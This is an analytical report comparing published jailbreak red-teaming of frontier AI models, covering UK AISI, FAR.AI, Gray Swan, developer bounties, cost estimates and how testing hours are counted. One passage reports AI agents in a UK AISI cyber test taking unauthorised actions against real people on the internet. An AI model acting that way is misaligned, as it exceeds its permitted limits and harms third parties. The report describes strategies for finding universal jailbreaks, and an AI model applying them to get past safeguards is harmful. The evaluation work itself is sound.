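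OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of multi-step cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 83.0% of the tasks when jailbroken and 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards running, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that figure fell to 0%.

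One strength of this design is that it measures whether an attacker can finish a long task while safeguards check every step, which is closer to the real concern in cybersecurity than a list of questions. But the 0% applies to one attack that OpenAI already knew about and had just fixed, much like Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its repair to Fable 5. According to the card, UK AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own tests, often within hours, so the automated search had not found them all.

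Four private red-teaming organisations began work on 3 June and continued for more than a month. OpenAI gave them a copy of the product that showed information a real attacker would never see, including the written reasoning of the model that decides what to block and live readings from the classifiers. OpenAI reports that it mitigated all of their findings before launch. Its account of this work omits the number and severity of the jailbreaks they found, so readers can't tell whether it mitigated a few minor problems or many serious ones. It also omits how many hours the firms spent.

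The card gives more specific results for the monitoring system alone, which caught 94.8% of high-risk biology conversations and 80.6% of cyber ones in a set of deliberately difficult cases. Missing about one in five cyber conversations is a lot, though many of the cases were borderline. The figures are hard to judge because OpenAI gives no false positive rate for this test, and a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much "potentially harmful activity" as those of earlier models, and that they can get in the way of harmless users.

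GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. The company says it retested jailbreaks from earlier rounds, ran new automated attacks and used both internal and external testers. The overview gives no success rates, participant numbers or testing hours, which leaves little evidence for the first model OpenAI has placed at its Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on fixed jailbreak prompts and on attacks that unfold over several turns.

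The improvement seems to come mainly from the model itself. In its account of preparing Astra, OpenAI says it concentrated on classifiers and other system-level protections for GPT-5.6, then invested further in training the model to refuse. Refusal training stopped very little in Anthropic's 2025 test. That result may no longer apply, since training methods have changed, but a better-trained model is still only one layer of the safeguards.

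A developer can't assume that a new version of a model will be as robust as the last. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, which says the company changed both models' refusal boundaries "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". He credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly and describes the problem as partly mitigated. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an external assessment, describes a related problem in an early variant, which rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when its biological classifiers were switched off. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the other safeguards made up for the early variant's weakness.

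OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* deals with a different threat, people who use a model's outputs to train a copy without the safeguards. OpenAI tested whether automated attackers could extract the model's hidden reasoning, which is especially useful for training such a copy. On average, 54.0% of the attacks worked on GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, and 0.2% worked on GPT-6.2 Astra after the update. OpenAI calls the test adaptive, which in this field means that the attackers adjust to the defence they face. If they did, the 0.2% is better evidence than the 0% on CyberGym, where OpenAI reran a known attack after fixing the weakness. The test did not measure how well the model withholds help with weapons or cyberattacks.

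### Gemini 4 and the rate per attempt

Gray Swan, a company that also red-teamed early versions of Anthropic's classifiers, has published figures for Google's Gemini 4 family. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon's figure was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra's figure for chemical weapons was 1.4%.

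Even when the success rate per attempt is low, repeated attempts raise the chance of a success. If attempts were independent, 20 attempts in chemistry would give about a 69% chance of at least one success against Neon, and about 25% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from failures and a developer may ban the account. A single success also gives an attacker much less than a universal jailbreak would. The figures are useful for comparing models under the same attacks, but they can't be compared with Anthropic's rate per thousand queries, which counts only methods that unlock most of a list.

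### Who sets the test

In its own programme, a developer picks the system that people attack, writes or approves the questions, decides what counts as success and chooses when to stop. These choices can tilt the results without any dishonesty, because each has several defensible options and the developer has an interest in the ones that produce favourable results.

Anthropic's programmes show how much red-teaming results depend on the developer's choices. The first system it tested was a prototype too strict to release. Anthropic's February demonstration ran for seven days, as planned, and participants found four successful methods. Had it ended after five days, no participant would have passed the last level and there would have been no universal jailbreak. The company also decided afterwards which of the four methods counted as universal. It counted one, though a more generous judge might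 have counted two.

Developers' best defence of their own testing is that somebody has to test the full stack before release, and only they have it. Outsiders can't attack an unreleased model, and they can't compare a jailbroken answer with the unsafeguarded baseline unless the developer provides one. Developers can also make the test harder than real-world conditions, as OpenAI did when it let testers see how the classifiers reacted. They have also published unfavourable results, including the universal jailbreak in Anthropic's demonstration and the regressions in GPT-6.2.

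Developers control access to unreleased models, but they can share it with outside testers. OpenAI let four firms and UK AISI see inside GPT-5.6's safeguards before launch. It gave SecureBio versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with and without safeguards on 26 October and had preliminary findings four days later, well before the release on 17 November. So the need to test before release doesn't explain why the developer should also choose the questions, set the stopping point or decide which results to publish. Developers can reasonably keep some details private, since a precise description of a working jailbreak would help attackers, but that doesn't justify withholding the number of jailbreaks found, how long they took to find or the share that still worked on launch day.

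## What have outside testers found?

Outside testers choose their own attacks and usually decide when to stop, so developers have less opportunity to bias the results. UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it has tested. In July 2026, FAR.AI, which combines mostly public techniques, jailbroke two of four leading models hundreds of times but could not jailbreak the other two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. However, UK AISI had jailbroken Sol in every round of its tests before the launch.

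### UK AISI's tests up to 2025

The safeguards chapter of the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though the report's summary mentions only vulnerabilities. *State of Jailbreaks*, by the institute's Xander Davies, describes a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user carry out a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. According to the chapter, these jailbreaks reliably extract prohibited information that is nearly as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

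UK AISI compares two anonymized models, Model A and Model B, released six months apart, to show how safeguards have improved. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on Model A and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on Model B.

Those two times measure different kinds of work. On Model A, the expert looked up and applied a publicly known weakness, so the 10 minutes leave out the time other people spent discovering it. On Model B, the expert had to invent a complex new attack, which worked on 89% of requests, compared with 98% for the attack on Model A. Some of the 40-fold increase therefore comes from the loss of a ready-made attack. That is a real improvement, and UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. But the 40-fold increase doesn't mean that inventing an attack became 40 times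 harder, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

UK AISI also found large differences between models and requests tested at around the same time:

| What differed | Less expert time | More expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (two recent models, biological misuse) | 30 minutes | More than ten times as long |
| Type of request (same model) | 10 minutes for a non-biological category | 5 hours for biological misuse |
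| Access to the model | 20 minutes for an open-weight model | 5 hours for a well-defended closed model |

A developer may build a classifier for one kind of misuse and leave other kinds to the model's refusal training. UK AISI suggests that biological misuse may also be easier to block because the information involved has fewer harmless uses, so a strict filter annoys fewer people. A result for biology is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model resists requests for cyberattacks. Protection can be uneven even within a category, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

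Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are especially hard to protect. Users can cheaply train away the refusals and switch off any separate classifiers, and the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. One alternative is to remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. UK AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found it effective and selective, but the protection might not last if someone trains the model further.

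Open-weight models affect how much protection the safeguards on closed models provide, because an attacker can use an open model instead. UK AISI estimated in 2026 that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In July, UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, jointly reported that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. These tests measure what models can do, not how well their safeguards work, but they give a rough idea of how long strong safeguards on a closed model can keep a cyber capability from becoming widely available.

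UK AISI found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' robustness to attack (an R² of 0.097). It measured capability with a set of difficult science questions, and robustness with attacks from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan. The competition covered many kinds of malicious request to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, so the figure may not hold for a narrow field such as biology. UK AISI attributes robustness mostly to the effort and money a developer puts into its defences. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands requests that the weaker model monitoring it doesn't.

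### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

UK AISI named the models in its 2026 results. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final version because the system it received had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier version, and nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed that the updates worked.

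The public account of UK AISI's testing of GPT-5.6 Sol comes from OpenAI, whose system card describes several rounds in which the institute reported jailbreaks and the company tried to fix them. UK AISI had grey-box access, meaning it could see part of how the system worked. Its testers got the same view of the safeguards at work as the private red-teaming firms, and OpenAI also gave UK AISI the exact wording of the policy those safeguards enforced.

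This access would make an attack much easier to develop. UK AISI's testers could see which safeguard had stopped a request and why, while an ordinary attacker learns only that the request failed. UK AISI therefore probably needed fewer hours than the same experts would have needed without this access. Grey-box access also protects against a false sense of security, since a safeguard that works only while attackers don't know its rules may fail once they work them out.

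UK AISI's findings are more serious because the institute found universal jailbreaks, the kind that OpenAI's safeguards were mainly designed to prevent. OpenAI worries less about a jailbreak for a single task, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak at each one will lose time and get worse results. Some of UK AISI's jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and they did not appear to lower the model's scores on public tests of offensive cyber skill.

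By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate each jailbreak that UK AISI reported, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. Its results support that expectation, because each round of repairs left the safeguards open to another universal jailbreak. The card doesn't show whether later rounds took longer, which would have shown whether the repairs were making jailbreaks harder to find.

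### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's test is easier to repeat across models. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, with a few of their own. Twenty-three of the 67 can be used alone to make a harmful request, and the other 44 strengthen or alter an attack. The team adapted public techniques instead of copying them, because developers tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate widely.

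These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500 from techniques that tend to work well. The team tested all 1,500 against each model.

Trying every combination on every harmful request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested the combinations in three stages. In each domain, a combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones. FAR.AI tested the combinations that passed both stages on the full set of 72 requests, using its 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

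| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |

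Many of the successful combinations share techniques, so the 448 that worked on Grok 4.5 are not 448 separate weaknesses. Success rates are more informative than these totals. An expert-guided combination was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues report a roughly tenfold increase, but they compare raw counts, even though the expert wrote only half as many combinations as there were random ones.

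Across the ten pairs of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, the expert's combinations tended to work best where the random ones did (a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates). FAR.AI concludes that the expert exploited known weak points more efficiently instead of discovering new ones. This is partly due to the study's design, which required the expert to build attacks from the same 67 techniques and use all 23 core techniques about equally. The expert also did not tailor combinations to a particular model, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

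Biology was the best-defended domain. Random search found no universal jailbreak for it on any of the four models, and the expert found none on Grok 4.5, although ten had worked on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. This fits UK AISI's finding that developers defend biology more heavily than other areas. However, FAR.AI's AI judges missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks in its accuracy check, which weakens its evidence that biology was the best defended. Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse in the four other domains.

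FAR.AI ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning setting and screened Fable 5 and Sol at a medium one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak because it has more chance to detect something wrong, so the difference in settings should have favoured Grok and Gemini, which did worse.

Another tester's ranking broadly agrees with FAR.AI's. The August index in F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026) ranks Fable 5 highest for security and Grok 4.5 lowest. F5 sells security products and uses its own scoring method, so the agreement supports the rough order of the models but not FAR.AI's cost figures.

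### What the cost figures mean

FAR.AI's headline cost is the amount it spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok 4.5, it found 63 at $58 each, which implies that it spent about $3,650 in total, or $3.65 per combination, with a success rate of 6.3%. Each jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro cost more, $278, because FAR.AI spent about $5 per combination and only 1.8% succeeded.

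Most of the difference between the two models comes from their success rates, and Gemini's is based on only 18 successes. If each combination were an independent try, the 95% range would be about $180 to $440 for Gemini and about $46 to $74 for Grok. Combinations that share techniques are not fully independent, so the true ranges are probably wider. Even so, Gemini seems to have been harder to jailbreak than Grok.

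The average is calculated for an attacker who has FAR.AI's whole toolkit but picks from it at random. Specialists built the toolkit, and the price doesn't include their time. Anyone who had the expert's list would need only one or two tries on average against Grok 4.5 and two or three against Gemini. In its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says its dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices.

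The post also claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that drew out harmful information "across every domain we tested". The technical results don't fully support this. The $58 is the average cost of finding a method that is universal in at least one domain, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

Timm and colleagues also calculate a more realistic cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the survivors on about a hundred more. The attacker stops at the first combination that passes. The expected cost is then roughly:

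price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates

The last factor adjusts for jailbreaks that are variations on one idea. Ten versions of the same trick give an attacker fewer independent chances of success than ten different tricks, so this adjustment raises the estimated cost.

The corrected estimate puts the cost of a universal jailbreak at $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and at $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of the four by the corrected estimate, at $206. The ranking of the models is therefore more dependable than the ranking of domains within a model.

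For a model with no known universal jailbreak, FAR.AI can't estimate the cost of finding one by dividing by the number found, which is zero, so it uses a statistical rule of thumb. If 1,000 independent tries all fail, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3 in 1,000. An attacker would then need to try more than 330 combinations on average, and FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost more than $14,200.

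This lower bound depends on how many combinations FAR.AI tried. If it had tried twice as many without success, the bound would have roughly doubled, but the model would be no safer. FAR.AI also gives the same $14,200 for every gap in its results, including biology on Grok and Gemini, so the figure can't show whether Fable 5 is more robust than Sol.

Some comparisons support FAR.AI's claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold, but others don't. The launch post compares $58, a simple average, with $14,200, a lower bound from the corrected method. With the corrected method for both, the gap is at least 139-fold for chemistry on Grok 4.5 but only at least 24-fold for cyber on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If an attacker skips the quick screening and tests every combination in full, Gemini's cyber cost rises to about $6,200 while the lower bound stays at $14,200, so the minimum gap shrinks to a little over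 twofold. The true gaps could be much larger. The order of the models is still the conclusion the data support best.

### Why Sol passed one test and failed the other

None of the 1,500 combinations FAR.AI tried broke GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, but UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for the model in every round of testing, often within hours. UK AISI also developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, but FAR.AI later found none in the week of 29 June.

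The most important difference is probably that UK AISI could adapt its attacks to a model's answers, while FAR.AI wrote all its attacks in advance and did not change them. FAR.AI left out methods that repeatedly query a model and adjust the attack, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that fixed attacks tend to reach a limit on the best-defended models, where adaptive ones can be particularly effective. UK AISI had introduced an automated technique in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against such models.

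UK AISI also knew far more about Sol's safeguards than FAR.AI did. FAR.AI used the same interface as any paying customer, and it scored the model's written answers but did not test it as an agent. Its testers attacked Sol in the week of 13 July, a few days after launch, when OpenAI had already worked on fixes for the jailbreaks UK AISI had reported. Those fixes may have blocked some of FAR.AI's combinations too, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference, since UK AISI expected similar jailbreaks to keep appearing.

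Both results can therefore be correct. Sol's safeguards stop an attacker who recombines familiar techniques, but not an expert who studies the system and keeps adjusting. FAR.AI intends its test as a minimum standard, so failing it is more informative than passing it. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, which shows that attacks other developers already block still work on them. Fable 5 passed, as Sol did, but the test doesn't show how it would fare against an expert with the access UK AISI had to Sol.

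The way testers select attacks can make other evaluations misleading too. UK AISI published a case study of monitors in November 2026 in which the selection of attacks undermined claims that the monitors were reliable.

### Repeated attempts

iAfrica, drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, described the launch of Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, the source of the per-attempt jailbreak rates for Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Its 17 benchmarks cover much more than misuse. They include cheating on tasks, political bias and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. On misuse, Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological weapons weaken under sustained pressure.

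The prompt-injection results give the share of cases in which an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. Attackers succeeded in 2.3% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures can't be used to estimate jailbreak rates, because a model may be good at ignoring hidden instructions and still help a user who asks for something harmful. But the same measure would suit jailbreaks, because it describes a persistent attacker better than a single-attempt rate does, and readers don't have to assume that attempts are independent to estimate the risk from repeated attempts.

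Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It is also releasing 12 new benchmarks developed with Nvidia, one of the companies whose models it ranks. Nvidia's poor result on prompt injection suggests that the partnership did not lead Gray Swan to favour it in that test.

*Proprietary Problems*, from Cisco, another security vendor, measured the effect of persistence more directly by testing 15 closed models against single-message attacks and then against attacks over several turns. Single messages succeeded about equally often against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%). Over several turns, the success rate rose to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5 and to more than twice that, 24.68%, against GPT-5.4.

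Multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single-turn attacks against three Amazon models, but their success rates were more than 54 percentage points higher against Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the multi-turn success rate by about 45 points. Test results for a model in one configuration may therefore be a poor guide to how it performs in another.

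### What testers can see and what they can publish

FAR.AI did not need developers' permission to test released models, and it published a ranking that names each one, so the public can compare them. The public report leaves out the working prompts, which attackers could use. FAR.AI shared a full version with the developers before publication, and governments, AI safety institutes and established security researchers can request it.

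Testers with inside access usually publish less than those without it. UK AISI left the names of models and developers out of its 2025 report, which it says was meant to illustrate trends, not to compare companies. As of late November 2026, AISI's list of posts had none devoted to the safeguards of Sol or Fable 5. OpenAI's card doesn't name the four private firms that tested Sol.

Participants in bug bounties face stricter limits. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that Anthropic and OpenAI both require a non-disclosure agreement for their programmes on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Researchers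 whose method also works on another company's model may not know whether the agreement allows them to warn that company.

Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for many developers, so he has direct experience and an interest in looser rules. He and Barton-Cooper accept that publishing a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it could help someone cause serious harm. They object to secrecy that continues after the developer has fixed it.

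Anthropic now runs a more open channel for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding after settling the timing with Anthropic. The company doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the channel's openness to outside pressure after the model's suspension in June.

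Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address instead. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and says he received only an automated reply. Google's users can mark an answer as unsafe but cannot explain how they obtained it. The two developers whose models did worst in FAR.AI's test therefore give outsiders fewer ways to report a jailbreak than Anthropic or OpenAI do.

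Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed delay. The agreements would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them and coordinate repairs. Cybersecurity has had such a body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the center, although the scheme depends on developers choosing to take part.

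Wider access also creates risks. To learn what a model can do without its safeguards, testers need a version with some of them switched off, and that version can cause harm during the test. UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Of the 19 actions the institute counted, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. In response, OpenAI said it would bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to agree on safer ways to run high-risk tests.

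## How are hours of human red-teaming counted, and can they be compared?

UK AISI needed about six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Participants in Anthropic's first bug bounty worked for an estimated 4,720 hours and found none. UK AISI timed its experts until they succeeded, while Anthropic added up the hours of everyone who took part. Because the hours were counted differently, the almost 800-fold gap doesn't measure how much harder Anthropic's prototype was to break.

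Testers estimate red-teaming hours from usage logs, ask participants how long they worked, time an expert, or add up the hours of several organisations. Each method leaves something out, and few published figures come with enough detail to convert one kind of hour into another.

### Hours estimated from usage logs

Anthropic could not watch its bounty participants work, so Sharma and colleagues estimated each participant's working time from the queries they sent. They divided the programme into equal time buckets and counted the full length of every bucket in which the participant sent at least one query.

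With 30-minute buckets, someone who sends one query at 10:05 and another at 10:50 gets credit for an hour. Someone who sends 50 queries between 10:00 and 10:30 gets credit for half an hour, and so does someone who spends the whole morning planning an attack and tries it once.

The result depends heavily on the bucket length, which Anthropic set using a survey. Partway through the programme, 69 participants reported how many hours they had worked. Anthropic paid $50 per response and told them the payment did not depend on the number they gave. It then chose the bucket length that brought the log-based total for these participants closest to their reported total, and applied that length to the whole programme.

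The estimate therefore includes time spent thinking, reading or practising on other models, as long as the respondents counted it. But it includes that time only on average, and doesn't separate careful planners from people who send queries quickly. Anthropic reached the figure of 4,720 hours by using the logs to extend the self-reported hours of 69 people to everyone else. Sharma and colleagues warn that people may have overstated their time, which would make the safeguards look more thoroughly tested than they were.

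The researchers also checked how well the method predicts hours. They randomly split the 69 respondents into a group of 45 and a group of 24, and repeated this 1,000 times. Each time, they set the bucket length using the larger group and used it to predict the total hours reported by the smaller one. To contain the true total 90% of the time, the interval had to be as wide as a nominal 99.9% interval. The resulting range for the whole programme is 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours is a cautious choice, close to the bottom of that range.

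Scripts can also inflate the estimate, because they can keep filling buckets when nobody is working. When Sharma and colleagues excluded queries that arrived more than 1.5 times as fast as the fastest manual use, their average estimate changed by less than 150 hours, but this check would miss a slow script. Parallel work leads to an underestimate, because a person's hours count the same whether they run one conversation or five at once.

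For the final system in the 2026 study, Cunningham and colleagues again used logs, but with five-minute buckets, and counted 1,736 hours. Short buckets leave out most pauses for thought. A person who sends a query every ten minutes for three hours is counted as working 90 minutes with five-minute buckets and the full three hours with 30-minute ones. The 1,736 hours are therefore probably not directly comparable with the earlier programme's 4,720, and the later programme may have been larger than it looks beside the earlier one.

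Participants sent about 198,000 queries in those 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour. That is nine or ten in every active five-minute bucket, more than most people could write while reading the replies, so scripts probably sent many of them. Automation weakens the study's main measure of robustness, high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, because a participant who automates an attack can add thousands of near-identical queries, which lowers the rate without making the safeguards stronger. A rate per hour would be a useful check, but Cunningham and colleagues give total hours for only one of their four systems.

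### Time until a success

Cunningham and colleagues asked participants how long they had spent developing the attacks that worked. The four universal jailbreaks against the older pair of classifiers took an average of 27 hours each. One participant found a universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier after 100 hours. The only high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find.

Those 30 hours come from the same programme as the 1,736. Its result could fairly be reported as one high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours or as one in 1,736 hours, an almost 60-fold difference. The smaller figure counts only the finder's time, not that of everyone who tried and failed. A developer that quotes programme totals will therefore seem to have much stronger safeguards than one whose model UK AISI has tested by timing how long it takes to break, even if an expert would need equally long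 to break either.

The minimum discovery time also depends on how many vulnerabilities testers find, because each find is another chance of a quick one. The final system had the longest minimum of the four, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, but it had only one find, while the older classifiers had 13. If discovery times varied at random around an average of 30 hours, the quickest of 13 would typically take a little over two hours. By average time, the final system's 30 hours is slightly below the cascade's 33 and well below the exchange classifier's average, which must be at least 50 because one of its two finds took 100. With so few finds, neither ranking means much. Cunningham and colleagues prefer the rate per query partly because they expect the other measures to depend more on how much testing each system received.

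UK AISI measures time to jailbreak, the working hours its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. This is the most direct of the methods for comparing two models, because one team does the work and the count ends at a definite result. However, the count includes only the hours after an expert begins work on a particular model. Davies, who leads the red team, said in a talk dated December 2025 that his team had been doing this work for two years and looked for new attacks as part of its daily work. The seven hours for Model B include none of that preparation.

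The value of an expert hour also changes over time. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks every time defenders have made progress, so an hour of its work in 2026 probably achieves more than an hour in 2024 did. If the team took five hours to break one model in 2024 and five hours to break another in 2026, the newer model would probably have the better safeguards. Davies calls the time needed to attack a model "a pretty rough metric" and says UK AISI is working on better ones.

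An hour of expert red-teaming can include a lot of automated work. When one model refused a request, UK AISI's red team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). UK AISI's published times don't separate the time experts worked from the time their programs ran. A team with better tools would record fewer hours against the same safeguards.

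Chance also affects these comparisons, because UK AISI gives only one time for each model. If an expert is equally likely to succeed in any hour, one success after seven hours is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true average anywhere from about two hours to about 280. If Models A and B were equally hard to break, Model B would still take at least 40 times as long in about 2% of comparisons. UK AISI's times are therefore fairly good evidence that Model B was harder to break, but the real difference could be much smaller or much larger than 40-fold. The tenfold gap it found between two developers is weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in the same direction, about 9% of the time. Experts who follow a routine probably vary less than this calculation assumes.

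### Whose hours go into the total

A programme's total hours also depend on which participants it counts. For the public demonstration of February 2025, Sharma and colleagues report about 3,700 hours by 339 people, without explaining how they estimated the hours. All 339 had passed at least one level, so the total leaves out anyone who tried and passed none. If there were, for example, 13,600 such people and each spent ten minutes trying, they would add about 2,270 hours, although their failures would be weak evidence of what a capable attacker could do. The number of people is also approximate, because the participant who found the universal jailbreak was a team of two.

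The total for Fable 5 is the least informative. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (June 2026) says that testers spent "thousands of hours in total" red-teaming the model's safeguards before launch and found no universal jailbreak. The testers were the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's staff. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours each contributed or whether they all counted hours in the same way. The total could describe 100 hours from UK AISI and 3,000 from less experienced testers, or the reverse, which would be a very different test.

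SecurityWeek separately reports more than 1,000 hours for an external bug bounty on Fable 5, which also produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't mention the bounty in its list of testers, so the "thousands" of hours may or may not include it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the model Anthropic restored on 1 July had an improved classifier, so red-teamers spent their hours before launch on an earlier version. The new classifier ought to make Fable 5 harder to jailbreak, so the earlier result is probably still relevant. But changing the safeguards can also introduce mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding software could act as effective jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the complete system each time it runs in a new environment.

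Some programmes test classifiers before any customer uses them. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes one that offered early access to an unreleased system on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model that the older pair of classifiers protected in the 2026 study. The developer can fix the flaws found at this stage, but the hours of testing then apply to the version before the fixes.

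The table compares the main programmes. "Not given" means that the published account leaves the item out.

| Programme | Hours | People | Skill | Access | Target version | Success bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first bounty | About 4,720, from logs matched to self-reports | 183 active | Screened; newcomers to full-time bug hunters | Description of the architecture; usually one retry after feedback | Prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, too strict to release | All ten answers, at half the baseline's detail |
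| Anthropic's public demonstration | About 3,700, method not given | 339 who passed a level | Open to anyone | Immediate automated grading | Chemical-weapons classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unchanged all week | One method for all eight questions |
| Bounty on the older classifiers | Not given (695,000 queries) | Not given | Bounty participants | Early access | Unreleased classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7 | All eight answers, at half the baseline's detail |
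| Bounty on the final system | 1,736, from logs in five-minute buckets | Not given | Bounty participants | Practice questions with rubrics | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a probe and a classifier | All eight answers, at half the baseline's detail |
| UK AISI on Model B | More than 7, until success | One expert | Specialist | Not given | Anonymised | High success rate on biological misuse requests (89% achieved) |
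| UK AISI on GPT-5.5 | About 6, until success | Not given | Specialists | Not given | Before OpenAI's later updates | Broad success on cyber requests (all those supplied) |
| Fable 5 before launch | "Thousands", pooled | Not given | Government, private and internal testers | Not given | Before the classifier added in June | "A wide range of cyber capabilities" |

Any two of these programmes differ in more than one respect, so none of the gaps in hours can be attributed to the safeguards alone. Comparisons within the UK AI Security Institute's own work are more reliable. Its experts needed 10 minutes for one category of request and five hours for another, and because the team and the model were the same, there are fewer explanations for the gap besides the safeguards.

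### What a null result rules out

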